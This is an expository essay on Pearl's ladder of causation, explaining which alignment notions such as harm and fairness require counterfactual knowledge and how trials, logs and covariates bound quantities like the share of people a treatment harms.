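# Which alignment concepts need counterfactual knowledge and which need only knowledge of interventions

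## The three rungs of causal knowledge

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the causal hierarchy, or ladder of causation, which classifies questions about cause and effect by the knowledge needed to answer them. It has three rungs. The first covers questions about what one observes, and the second covers questions about what happens when one intervenes. The third covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened to the same person or system under a condition that did not hold.

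The hierarchy matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, because many of the field's central terms are causal. Harm, manipulation, responsibility, fairness and side effects all involve comparing what an AI system did with some alternative, but their formal definitions differ in the comparison they use. Some require only the average results of each action, which experiments can measure. Others require knowledge of how the same person would have fared had the system acted differently, and experiments generally cannot determine that.

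Suppose an evaluator, meaning anyone who must judge an AI system from logs, experiments, repeated runs or access to its internals, suspects that a chatbot is bad for people. The evaluator could ask three questions. Do users of this chatbot fare worse than other people? Would giving people the chatbot make them fare worse? Would this user, who is now unwell, have fared better without it? Survey data can answer the first question but not the second, since lonely people may seek out chatbots and would fare worse anyway. A randomised experiment can answer the second, because chance decides who receives the chatbot. Even a perfect experiment leaves the third open, because this user had the chatbot and nobody can observe how they would have fared without it.

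In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) matched the rungs with seeing, doing and imagining. His examples of third-rung questions include whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him. Anyone who can work out counterfactuals can also work out the effects of interventions, and from those what one would observe, but being able to answer questions on a lower rung is not enough to answer those on a higher one.

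### Structural causal models

The structural causal model underlies all three rungs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Once the background variables, called the noise, have values, the functions determine the values of all the others, so one full setting of the noise can represent one unit, such as a single person, case or episode.

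An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function for a variable X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. The potential outcome Y(x) is the value that Y then takes for a given unit. Y(x) varies from unit to unit because the noise does.

Bareinboim and colleagues use one medical example to illustrate all three rungs. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients have hypertension, and 95% of them do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. Resistant patients always survive with the drug and survive 70% of the time without it. Other patients always die with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it.

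The drug appears very effective on the first rung, where 74% of the patients who took it survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. On the second rung it appears harmful, since 25% of patients would survive if a health official gave it to everyone and 40% would survive if the official withheld it from everyone. The results differ because the doctors prescribed according to hypertension, and so mostly gave the drug to resistant patients.

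The third rung covers counterfactual questions, such as how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. Answering such a question takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3% of the population, and the resistant ones among them only 1.05%. So the probability that such a patient was resistant is about 2.2%.
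2. Change the action. Replace the doctors' rule with the constant "give the drug".
3. Predict. With the drug resistant patients live and the others die, so about 2.2% of these patients would have lived.

The same steps give 11% for the untreated patients who survived, so the drug would have killed the other 89%. No trial could have sampled these patients under the other treatment. The model produces these figures by applying the same noise to both treatments, and trial results do not reveal that part of a model.

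### The marginal-versus-joint test

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a test for which rung a quantity is on. Y(1) is a unit's outcome with treatment, and Y(0) is its outcome without. The marginal distribution of each outcome describes how that outcome varies across units. The joint distribution describes how often each pair of values occurs in the same unit. A quantity is on the second rung if it depends only on marginal distributions, and on the third if it needs the joint distribution, a nested counterfactual (explained below) or an individual's unobserved outcome.

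The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is a second-rung quantity, even though it averages differences within individuals. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and each of those averages depends on only one marginal distribution. A randomised experiment estimates both. Most other summaries of these differences, such as the share of people for whom the difference is negative, cannot be split this way.

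Wu and Wang show how much groups with equal averages can differ. They imagine two subgroups of patients, in each of which 40% would survive without treatment and 60% with it.

| Response to treatment | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| Survives only if treated (benefits) | 20% | 50% |
| Survives only if untreated (harmed) | 0% | 30% |
| Survives either way | 40% | 10% |
| Dies either way | 40% | 10% |
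| Total surviving if untreated | 40% | 40% |
| Total surviving if treated | 60% | 60% |

A trial of any size would give the same two survival rates in A as in B. Yet the treatment harms nobody in A, while in B it kills three in ten of all patients, who would have lived without it. The answers to retrospective questions also differ: one in three treated survivors in A owe their survival to the treatment, compared with five in six in B. Even someone who knew the whole table would not know which row a particular patient belonged to, so Wu and Wang treat claims about individuals as a separate and more demanding layer within the third rung.

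Nested counterfactuals arise when an evaluator asks how a cause works. Suppose a chatbot keeps people up at night, and the evaluator wants to know how much of its effect on well-being doesn't come from lost sleep. The evaluator could fix everybody's sleep at eight hours and compare people with and without the chatbot. This measures the "controlled direct effect", which belongs on the second rung because it only involves intervening on the chatbot and sleep together. Alternatively, the evaluator could ask what would happen if each person had the chatbot but slept as much as they would have without it. That outcome, written Y(1, M(0)) with M for sleep, is a nested counterfactual, and it combines two conditions that no one person can be in at once. The "natural direct effect" is built on it and belongs on the third rung. Wu and Wang decline to recommend the controlled effect as a general substitute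 for the natural one, partly because there may be no sensible way to intervene on the intermediate variable.

A coupling is an assumption that fixes the joint distribution when only the marginal distributions are known. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) uses a fictitious drug trial to show how much the choice of coupling can matter. Health scores in the trial average about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is unusually low. What she would have scored at dose 6 depends on the coupling.

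De Lara gives two models. In one, a patient's personal deviation from the average is the same at every dose, so everybody keeps their rank and Alice would have scored about 6.9. In the other, the deviation changes sign above dose 5, so the patients who do worst at dose 4 do best at dose 6, and Alice would have scored about 12.6. Both models reproduce every result of the trial. A doctor might have good biological reasons to reject the second, odder model, but those reasons would have to come from outside the trial. De Lara complains that analysts in much applied work use the first kind of model by default, because adding noise to an average is a natural way to write an equation, and don't mention that they have chosen a coupling.

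### The causal hierarchy theorem

Such examples are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that the rungs almost never "collapse". A rung collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every model that agrees with the given model on all the lower-rung facts also agrees with it on all the higher-rung facts. If the third rung collapsed to the second, a sufficiently complete set of experiments would be enough to work out any counterfactual.

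"Almost never" has an exact meaning here. The proof represents models by their third-rung facts, as points in a space of finite dimension, and the points at which any collapse occurs have volume zero. Put differently, if one drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over that space, the probability of drawing one that collapses would be zero. (The second rung in fact never collapses to the first. The qualification is needed only for the third.)

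Two models in the same work illustrate the failure. In both, half of patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is statistically independent of treatment. In the first model, recovery depends on a hidden coin flip and the treatment does nothing. In the second, patients whose coin lands heads recover only if treated, and those whose coin lands tails recover only if untreated. A randomised trial would find a 50% recovery rate in both arms under either model. But for a patient who took the treatment and died, the probability that they would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. An investigator could therefore run every possible experiment on treatment and recovery and still not know whether the treatment killed this patient.

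The theorem rules out recovering all counterfactuals from experiments, but experiments can still settle some of them. It also applies only to inference without further assumptions, and much of causal inference consists of finding assumptions that help. Finally, real systems are not random draws, because people build machines to behave predictably, and collapse occurs in predictable machines.

The simplest case is a model in which Y copies X. Any other model that agrees with it about experiments must also have Y copying X for every unit, so the two models agree about counterfactuals too. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give the general reason for fully deterministic models. If each intervention has one certain result, each marginal distribution puts all its weight on a single outcome. Only one joint distribution fits these marginals, the one in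 which those outcomes occur together, so no further information about how the outcomes are coupled is needed.

Ibeling and Icard also prove a version of the theorem that does not depend on a notion of volume. In this version, the experimental facts from which all counterfactuals follow form a "meager" set, a topological term for a set with too many gaps to contain any solid region. This limits what can be tested. A hypothesis is verifiable if some series of statistical tests keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below some bound and, if it is true, comes to accept it as the data grow without limit. The verifiable hypotheses about experimental results correspond exactly to the open sets, which are solid regions of the relevant kind, and a meager set contains none except the empty one. So nobody can verify an assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual inferences from experiments,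 even with unlimited samples from every conceivable experiment.

The proof relies on a small change to the causal model. Suppose half of users fare well with or without the chatbot and half fare badly either way. We can alter the model so that the chatbot helps 1% of people, taken from those who fared badly, and harms another 1%, taken from those who fared well. If we also adjust the noise to keep the averages the same, every experiment gives the same results as before, but the share of people harmed by the chatbot rises from zero to 1%. Ibeling and Icard show that such a change is possible except in a meager set of cases. The change alters specific quantities, including the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, so their result is stronger than showing only that experiments leave some counterfactual undetermined.

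### Wording, conventions and identifiability

The grammar of a claim does not determine its rung. Pearl points out that "What will happen if we double the price?" can be rephrased as "What would happen had the price been twice its current value?" The second version sounds counterfactual, but to answer it a shopkeeper still needs only the average response to the new price. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) observes that most of the questions researchers call counterfactual similarly involve only one potential outcome at a time, and that the standard assumptions of causal inference cover only such questions. For example, "Without the chatbot, users would have slept an hour longer on average" is a second-rung claim. "The chatbot harms 5% of its users" is a third-rung claim, even though it has no "would have", because it counts the people whose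 outcome with the chatbot is worse than their outcome without it.

Technical names are also an unreliable guide to a concept's rung. Wu and Wang place "counterfactual parity" on the second rung. This fairness condition requires the rate of favourable decisions to be the same whether one sets everybody's group membership to one value or the other. They place "counterfactual fairness", which requires the same decision for each individual either way, on the third.

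The effect of treatment on the treated is harder to place. It is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among units that received the treatment. For the chatbot, it is the average difference the chatbot makes to the people who chose to use it. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, treat it as counterfactual because it combines the choice people made with the outcome they would have had under the opposite choice. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, also place it on the third rung. Wu and Wang place it on the second. The effect depends on the marginal distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) within the treated group, not on how the two outcomes are related within one person.

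The effect on the treated is useful to know, whatever it is called. In the medical example above, the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points across the whole population. But of the patients the doctors actually treated, 74% survived and only 60% would have survived without the drug, a gain of 14 points. The doctors were right to prescribe the drug as they did, even though giving it to everyone would be a bad policy.

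An evaluator can get that 60% without knowing anyone's noise. Shpitser and Pearl show that if records contain the factors that influence both treatment and outcome, the evaluator can take the survival rate of untreated patients at each level of those factors and reweight the rates to match the treated group. In the example, the factor is hypertension. Untreated patients survive in 70% of cases with it and about 31% without it, and 74% of the treated have it, which gives 60%. When only two actions are possible, the evaluator can instead combine ordinary records with a trial in which nobody gets the drug. The trial's survival rate is a weighted average of the rates for patients who would ordinarily go without the drug and patients who would ordinarily take it. Ordinary records give the rate for those who go without it, so subtraction gives the rate for those who take it. With many possible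 doses, the subtraction no longer isolates one group, and Shpitser and Pearl draw causal diagrams in which observational data determine the ordinary effect of a dose but not its effect on people who took a different dose.

The dispute about the label is therefore a matter of convention, as Wu and Wang say, and they add that it implies no disagreement about what the data can establish. Their convention seems more useful for an evaluator because it reserves the third rung for quantities that require a coupling.

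The example also shows that a quantity's rung does not determine whether it is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions fix it to a single value. Its rung depends only on its definition, but its identifiability also depends on the data and the assumptions. An evaluator who has only usage logs, and no record of why people took up the chatbot, may be unable to identify even its average effect, which is a second-rung quantity. A third-rung quantity, however, can be identifiable. Suppose the doctors in Wu and Wang's example assume that the treatment never harms anyone. The trial's 40% and 60% then identify the share who benefit as exactly 20%. Without the assumption, the trial yields only bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. The trial cannot test the assumption, because the survival rates are the same in subgroup B, where the treatment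 harms three patients in ten.

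## What experiments can and cannot pin down

The width of the bounds on a third-rung quantity depends on the evaluator's data. The data may come from a randomised trial, from usage logs that record who used a system and how they fared, or from both. Either source may include covariates, which are facts about people recorded beforehand, such as age or earlier health.

Logs alone put only loose bounds on a chatbot's effects. Suppose that 30% of a population use a chatbot and fare well, 20% use it and fare badly, 40% go without and fare well, and 10% go without and fare badly. If everybody used the chatbot, between 30% and 80% would fare well, because 30% already fare well with it and 20% already fare badly with it. The bounds are even wider for the share of people the chatbot harms, meaning those who would fare well without it and badly with it. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 60%,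 because only users who fare badly and non-users who fare well could belong to this group. *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that no analysis of such logs can improve on bounds of this kind without further assumptions.

We can learn both marginal distributions from a randomised trial, because each group is a random sample of the population and its results estimate how the whole population would fare under that treatment. We can't learn the coupling between them this way, because no participant belongs to both groups.

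### Bounds from a trial alone

Suppose 50% of patients in a trial survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. Let h be the share of patients the treatment harms, P(Y(0)=1, Y(1)=0), where 1 stands for survival. Once we choose a value for h, the two survival rates fix everything else. The treatment would kill h of the 50% who survive untreated, so 50% − h survive either way. Similarly, 20% − h die either way and 30% + h benefit. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the one number that the trial leaves undetermined a "slack variable".

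No group can have a negative size, so h must lie between 0 and 20%. For any pair of survival rates, the same argument gives

max(0, P(Y(0)=1) − P(Y(1)=1)) ≤ h ≤ min(P(Y(0)=1), P(Y(1)=0)).

The lower bound is above zero only if the treatment reduces survival on average. The upper bound holds because the treatment can harm only people who would survive without it and who die with it. Every value in between corresponds to a possible population, so nobody can tighten these bounds using the trial alone. Here are three of the populations that fit the example:

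| Response to treatment | h = 0% | h = 10% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives only if untreated (harmed) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Survives only if treated (benefits) | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Survives either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The share who benefit minus the share harmed always equals the average effect, here 30 percentage points, so bounds on one share give bounds on the other.

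The bounds are widest when outcomes are evenly split. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines an online platform that tests two versions of a product and finds that half of the users shown each version click. Switching versions might affect nobody, or it might make half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

The gap between the bounds equals the smallest of the four survival and death rates in the trial's two arms. So a trial alone fixes h only if one of those rates is zero, as Dawid and Senn prove. For example, if every untreated patient dies, the treatment can't kill anyone who would have lived without it. Dawid and Senn call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs".

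Outcomes are more often nearly certain than certain, but experiments can still give a narrow range when the outcome of concern is rare. Suppose 1% of people would have a mental health crisis without a chatbot and 1.5% would have one with it. The share who would have a crisis only if they used the chatbot then lies between 0.5% and 1.5%. This range is narrow in absolute terms, though its upper end is three times its lower end.

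### Adding usage logs

Combining a trial with logs can reveal harm that neither reveals alone. In the earlier trial, 50% of patients survived without the treatment and 80% survived with it. If only 45% survive in the logs, where patients choose for themselves, the treatment must kill at least 5% of the population, because letting patients choose differs from treating nobody only for those who take the treatment. If 85% survived in the logs instead, the treatment would again harm at least 5%, because extending it to those who declined it would reduce survival to 80%.

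The logs can also lower the upper bound, because patients who took the treatment and survived, or declined it and died, can't belong to the harmed group. Tian and Pearl derived the complete set of such bounds by linear programming, a method for finding the highest and lowest values a quantity can take under given constraints.

*Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (Li and Pearl, 2022) applies these bounds to simulated vaccine data. In the trial, 53% of 1,500 vaccinated people and 48% of 1,500 unvaccinated people escape infection, so the share who benefit from the vaccine could be anywhere from 5% to 52%. Another 1,500 people choose for themselves whether to take the vaccine. Infection is escaped by 210 of the 660 who take it and 90 of the 840 who decline it. Adding these data narrows the bounds to 33% and 41%.

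Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective because at least a third of people benefit. But the average gain is only five percentage points, so the same data imply that the vaccine harms between 28% and 36% of people. Shpitser and Pearl's subtraction, described in the previous section, shows that most of the harm falls on those who chose the vaccine. Among them, about 32% escaped infection, and about 95% would have escaped without the vaccine. Among those who declined it, about 11% escaped, and about 70% would have escaped with it. The logs are so informative because people in this invented population mostly choose the option that is worse for them.

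Logs often help less. In an example from Dawid and Senn, 49% of patients in a trial recover with treatment and 21% recover without it. The trial alone puts the share harmed between 0 and 21%, and adding logs only lowers the upper bound to 12%. Li and Pearl provide formulas that an evaluator can use to calculate the expected improvement before deciding whether to collect logs. The formulas treat all possible values of the relevant log statistics as equally likely. The expected improvement is greatest when both trial rates are near 50%. For the vaccine, the formulas predict that logs will raise the lower bound by about 22 points. In another example, 10% of a car dealer's customers buy with a discount and 90% buy without it. The expected gain there is one point, and Li and Pearl advise the dealer against collecting logs.

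Even both sources together rarely give a single value. Dawid and Senn show that they do so only if either treatment or no treatment has a certain outcome among the people who would choose the treatment, and the same holds among those who would decline it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, find this certainty in a published example in which the combined data put the share of men harmed at exactly 21%. They describe the patients as "exceptionally adept" at avoiding certain death, because the men who declined the treatment would all have died with it and the men who took it would all have died without it.

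These calculations also assume that the trial and the logs describe the same kind of people. Dawid and Senn doubt that this often holds. They cite an arthritis study that compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others, under nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two halves differed considerably at the start, and even the results for those who received lumiracoxib differed between the halves. A trial and a set of logs may differ more than two halves of one study.

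Observational and trial data can be partly checked against each other. If 20% of the population both use a chatbot and fare badly, then at least 20% should fare badly in a trial that assigns it to everyone. If the trial figure is lower by more than chance would explain, the two sources are inconsistent. The trial may have involved different people or a different treatment. For example, using a chatbot for two weeks because a researcher asked is not the same as relying on it for a year.

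### Adding covariates

Covariates let an evaluator compute bounds separately for each kind of person and then average them. Suppose half of the patients in the trial with 50% survival untreated and 80% with treatment have a mild form of the disease, and half have a severe form. Mild cases survive 90% of the time untreated and 85% of the time with treatment. For severe cases the rates are 10% and 75%. The treatment therefore harms between 5% and 15% of mild cases and between 0 and 10% of severe cases, which averages to between 2.5% and 12.5% of all patients. Without the covariate, the range was 0 to 20%.

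*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) uses covariates in this way to narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds without further assumptions. Kallus proves that the averaged bounds are the tightest that a trial with covariates allows, and develops a method for estimating them when there are too many covariates to analyse each combination separately. His lower bound is above zero whenever some group identifiable from the covariates does worse on average with the treatment, even if the population as a whole does better.

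Kallus tests the method on data from a large French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with counselling from a public provider and from a private one. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average employment rate, so a policymaker might well approve the change. Without covariates, the lower bound on the share of people harmed by it is zero. With covariates collected before the programmes began, the lower bound and its confidence limit are both above zero, which means that some people who would have found work with private counselling would remain unemployed with public counselling. Moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling would also harm some of them. But the covariates predicted employment poorly, and the upper bounds stayed at roughly a quarter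 of the population, so Kallus could not establish whether a change would harm few people or many.

Better predictors would narrow the bounds. In one of Kallus's simulations, the bounds start at 0 and 50% and move toward 25% as the predictors improve. The two bounds are equal only if, for practically every kind of person, the outcome of at least one option is certain.

When outcomes are more varied than success or failure, evaluators may also want to know how badly the treatment harms people. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) bounds the average effect on the worst-affected part of a population, such as a tenth. Nobody can identify those people, but the average effect on them can be no better than the average effect on the tenth whose covariates predict the worst effects. Applied to a hypothetical change in the French counselling services, the method again finds a small overall benefit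 but a negative effect on a substantial group.

### Assumptions that give a single value

An evaluator who needs a single number has to assume something about the coupling. For a yes-or-no outcome, that means picking one value of h within the bounds. Data can refute that value only by narrowing the bounds enough to exclude it.

The previous section's assumption that the treatment never harms anyone is called monotonicity. In the 50% and 80% example, it implies that 30% of people benefit. It is useful for estimating benefit but not harm, which it assumes to be zero.

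Data can at least refute monotonicity. It is false if the treatment lowers survival in any recognisable group, as it does for the mild cases above. Tian and Pearl give another test: under monotonicity, the survival rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the two trial rates. The vaccine data fail this test, since only 20% of people escape infection under free choice, compared with 48% and 53% in the trial. Passing the test would show only that zero harm remains possible.

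Independence is the assumption that how a person would fare untreated gives no information about how they would fare treated. The share harmed is then the share who survive untreated times the share who die treated, which is 50% × 20% = 10%. The assumption is hard to believe in medicine, where healthier patients tend to do better either way. A simple trial can never refute it, because any two survival rates are compatible with it, but adding logs sometimes can. For the vaccine, independence implies that about 23% are harmed, which is below the 28% minimum from the combined data.

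Assuming a specific correlation between the two outcomes also gives a single value for the share harmed. In the 50% and 80% example, that share is 10% − 20% × r, where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 gives 5%. The survival rates limit r to between −0.5 and 0.5, and those extremes give the original bounds of 20% and 0. An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can use a range for it. Wu and Wang report recent arguments that a positive correlation is often reasonable, which in this example would lower the upper bound from 20% to 10%. Assuming a positive correlation seems to me a better default than monotonicity, since it leaves open whether the treatment harms anyone.

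Outcomes on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure or a well-being score, need stronger assumptions. Monotonicity is no longer enough, because we can know that nobody gets worse without knowing who improves by how much. A single correlation isn't enough either. Analysts can instead use a copula, a formula that joins two marginal distributions into one joint distribution, and vary its parameters to see how much the answer changes.

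Rank preservation, the strictest common choice, means that every patient keeps their rank when the dose changes. It is the coupling in the first of De Lara's two models. If the outcome is yes or no, the same idea gives the smallest share harmed that is consistent with the trial data, which is 0 in the survival example.

Some methods avoid choosing a coupling. Conformal inference gives each person a range that should contain their individual treatment effect with a stated probability, such as 90%. Wu and Wang note that these ranges are often too wide to be informative, although a 2025 method narrows them by assuming a positive correlation.

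Combining several trials can sometimes identify a joint distribution of outcomes that a single trial can't. Wu and Wang describe work from 2025 and 2026 that does this for yes-or-no outcomes. For example, suppose a second trial, in a healthier population, finds survival rates of 70% untreated and 84% treated. Assume that in both populations the treatment has the same chance of saving someone who would otherwise die, and the same chance of killing someone who would otherwise live. The treated survival rates from the two trials then give two equations with these two chances as the unknowns. Solving them shows that the treatment saves 70% of those who would otherwise die and kills 10% of those who would otherwise live, so it harms 5% of patients in the first trial. A third trial could refute the assumption if its results didn't match these chances.

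### Identifying every counterfactual

All of these assumptions target particular quantities. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, look for assumptions that would determine every counterfactual in a structural causal model at once. With independent noise terms and unlimited data, knowing which variables cause which is enough to answer every second-rung question, but not every third-rung one.

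However, an evaluator doesn't have to recover the true noise. Chen and Du show that two models agree on all counterfactuals if the noise in each equation of the first can be translated into the noise in the matching equation of the second without changing the results. They then look for kinds of models in which the data guarantee such a translation. For example, observational data determine every counterfactual if the causal order is known, the noise terms are independent, and each variable always rises with its own noise when its causes are held fixed. Chen and Du build neural networks with this structure, and their experiments support the theory.

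The assumption is strong largely because it requires outcomes to rise with the noise. In both of De Lara's models of the drug trial, one can calculate Alice's personal deviation from her dose and score. But scores rise with that deviation at every dose only in the first model, so the assumption excludes the second. Ibeling and Icard's theorem implies that no experiment could verify an assumption this strong.

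The assumption that each outcome can be traced back to a single value of the noise also fits yes-or-no outcomes badly. With only two possible outcomes, the noise could take only two values. The survival rates with and without treatment would then have to be equal or add up to 100%, which rules out rates such as 50% and 80%.

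## Harm

In the examples so far, a chatbot or a drug harmed a person if that person would have fared better without it. Philosophers call the general version of this idea the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. This is the most widely accepted account, and it belongs on the third rung.

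Harm also has a second-rung definition, under which an action harms a group if it makes the group's average outcome worse. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend a version based on expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A randomised experiment can establish harm in this sense, but the definition doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. It gives the same result for Wu and Wang's two subgroups of patients, although the treatment harms nobody in one and many in the other.

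### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula that an algorithm can use. "Had it not happened" is often ambiguous, so they compare the action with a default action, which the person asking about harm has to choose. For the harm a medicine does, the default might be a placebo. For a doctor's negligence, it might be standard care. If an agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

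h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)).

Here ā is the default action, U measures how good the result is for the person affected, and the sum covers every outcome y\* that the default might have produced. The probabilities come from Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. The "max" sets the harm to zero whenever the default would have been no better. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

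For any one person, benefit minus harm is just the difference between the two utilities. Averaging over people gives a theorem:

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit − expected harm.

The left-hand side is on the second rung, but each term on the right is on the third. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any increase in harm if the benefit increases by slightly more. Richens and colleagues propose that agents instead maximise expected utility minus λ times the expected harm, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". With λ = 1, an agent accepts one unit of harm only in return for at least two units of benefit.

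Richens and colleagues illustrate the point with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so they would look the same in a trial that measured only survival. Yet Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it too.

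In their causal model, each patient has three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Treatment 1 saves the 30% who are neither robust nor resistant. It harms nobody, because the only patients who die after receiving it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 saves the 40% who are neither robust nor allergic, but it kills everyone with the allergy. It therefore harms the 10% of patients (50% × 20%) who are both allergic and robust, since they would have survived untreated.

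The 10% figure assumes that the allergy is independent of robustness. Without that assumption, the survival rates alone would only place the figure between 0 and 20%, as in the previous section.

### Can an objective based on outcomes avoid harm?

A designer who knew about the allergy could penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. The result would still be a "factual objective", meaning a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Most reward functions in machine learning are factual objectives, as are learned models of human ratings that take only these inputs. Richens and colleagues prove that any fix that uses a factual objective fails under some change in the environment.

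"Counterfactual Harm" defines an action as strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if maximising it can lead an agent to take a strictly harmful action. Theorem 3 shows that when an agent maximises the user's own utility, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes that objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. Theorem 4 shows the same for any factual objective.

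The theorems assume that, for any two of the actions in question, the best result of either is better than the worst result of the other. Theorem 3 requires this of the default action and one other, and Theorem 4 requires it of the default and two others.

To see how Theorem 3 works, suppose that half of patients survive untreated, and that a treatment also gives each patient a 50% chance of surviving, independently of whether they would have survived without it. The treatment saves a quarter of patients and kills another quarter. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between treating and not treating, so it may choose the treatment and do harm without raising the overall survival rate.

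For Theorem 4, suppose 50% of patients survive without treatment, and 50% survive with either treatment A or treatment B. B harms 25% of patients. In one environment, A harms nobody, because the same people survive with it as without it. In another, A harms 50%, because it kills everyone who would have lived and saves everyone who would have died. The survival rates are the same in both environments, so any factual objective must rank A and B in the same order in both. An agent that picks A is therefore needlessly harmful in the environment where A harms 50%, and one that picks B is needlessly harmful where A harms nobody.

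The proof assumes that the agent chooses between alternatives to the default action. If the agent could also choose the default, the conclusion would not hold for an objective that rewards only that action. Such an objective can never be strictly harmful, because the default does zero harm relative to itself and no action can do less.

The theorems show that a damaging change in the environment exists, but not that systems in use are likely to encounter it or that the resulting harm would be large. Theorem 3 also depends on exact ties in expected utility. If a single action has the highest expected utility, no other action matches it, so an agent that takes it cannot be strictly harmful.

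A more important limitation is that no experiment on survival could distinguish the two environments in the proof of Theorem 4. Richens and colleagues prove that their harm-penalised objective is never strictly harmful, but an agent using it must already have the correct causal model. The theorem therefore shows that reliably avoiding harm, in their sense, requires knowledge of the coupling, but it doesn't show how a system could acquire that knowledge. They suggest replacing the harm with its upper bound when the model is unknown. That keeps an agent from doing more harm than it should, but the upper bound is 20% for both of their treatments, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer treatment 1.

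### A drug dose and an investment

Near-ties probably matter more in practice than exact ties, because an agent that maximises utility will accept a lot of harm for a small gain. Richens and colleagues show this with aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trial results. The average improvement in symptoms is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. Compared with that dose, a slightly lower one reduces the expected harm, measured against taking no drug, by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. Halving the harm reduces the improvement by just 0.2%.

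The harm is already very small at 19.3 mg, however. With the model's parameters, their formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Only about 0.4% of patients would be worse off than without the drug. This explains why even a harm aversion of 100 lowers the best dose only to 17.3 mg. The figures also depend on the model's assumption that each patient has the same random deviations at every dose, a coupling that the trials could not test. De Lara's complaint about unstated couplings applies here.

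The coupling is easier to defend in the paper's other example. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, and her return follows a bell-shaped distribution with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead. An assistant that also penalises the variance of the return multiplies the investment if the penalty is low and cancels it if the penalty is high. It never makes the clever trade, even though Alice could only gain from it. Variance does not distinguish losses that the assistant causes from losses that the market would have caused anyway.

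An assistant that penalises harm relative to a default of leaving the investment alone makes the clever trade if its harm aversion is above about 12. Below that, it too multiplies the investment by 20. If the assistant's trades are too small to move prices, an evaluator could calculate the harm in this example from market records, because the market would have behaved the same way whatever the assistant did.

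### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a different definition. They compare the outcome with a default utility, which is a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect, instead of comparing the action with a default action. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's outcome is worse than the default utility.
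2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here means actual causation, which the section on responsibility covers in full. Actual causation allows one to hold some other facts as they actually were when asking what would have happened under the alternative. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which further requires that the alternative would not really have led to something even worse.

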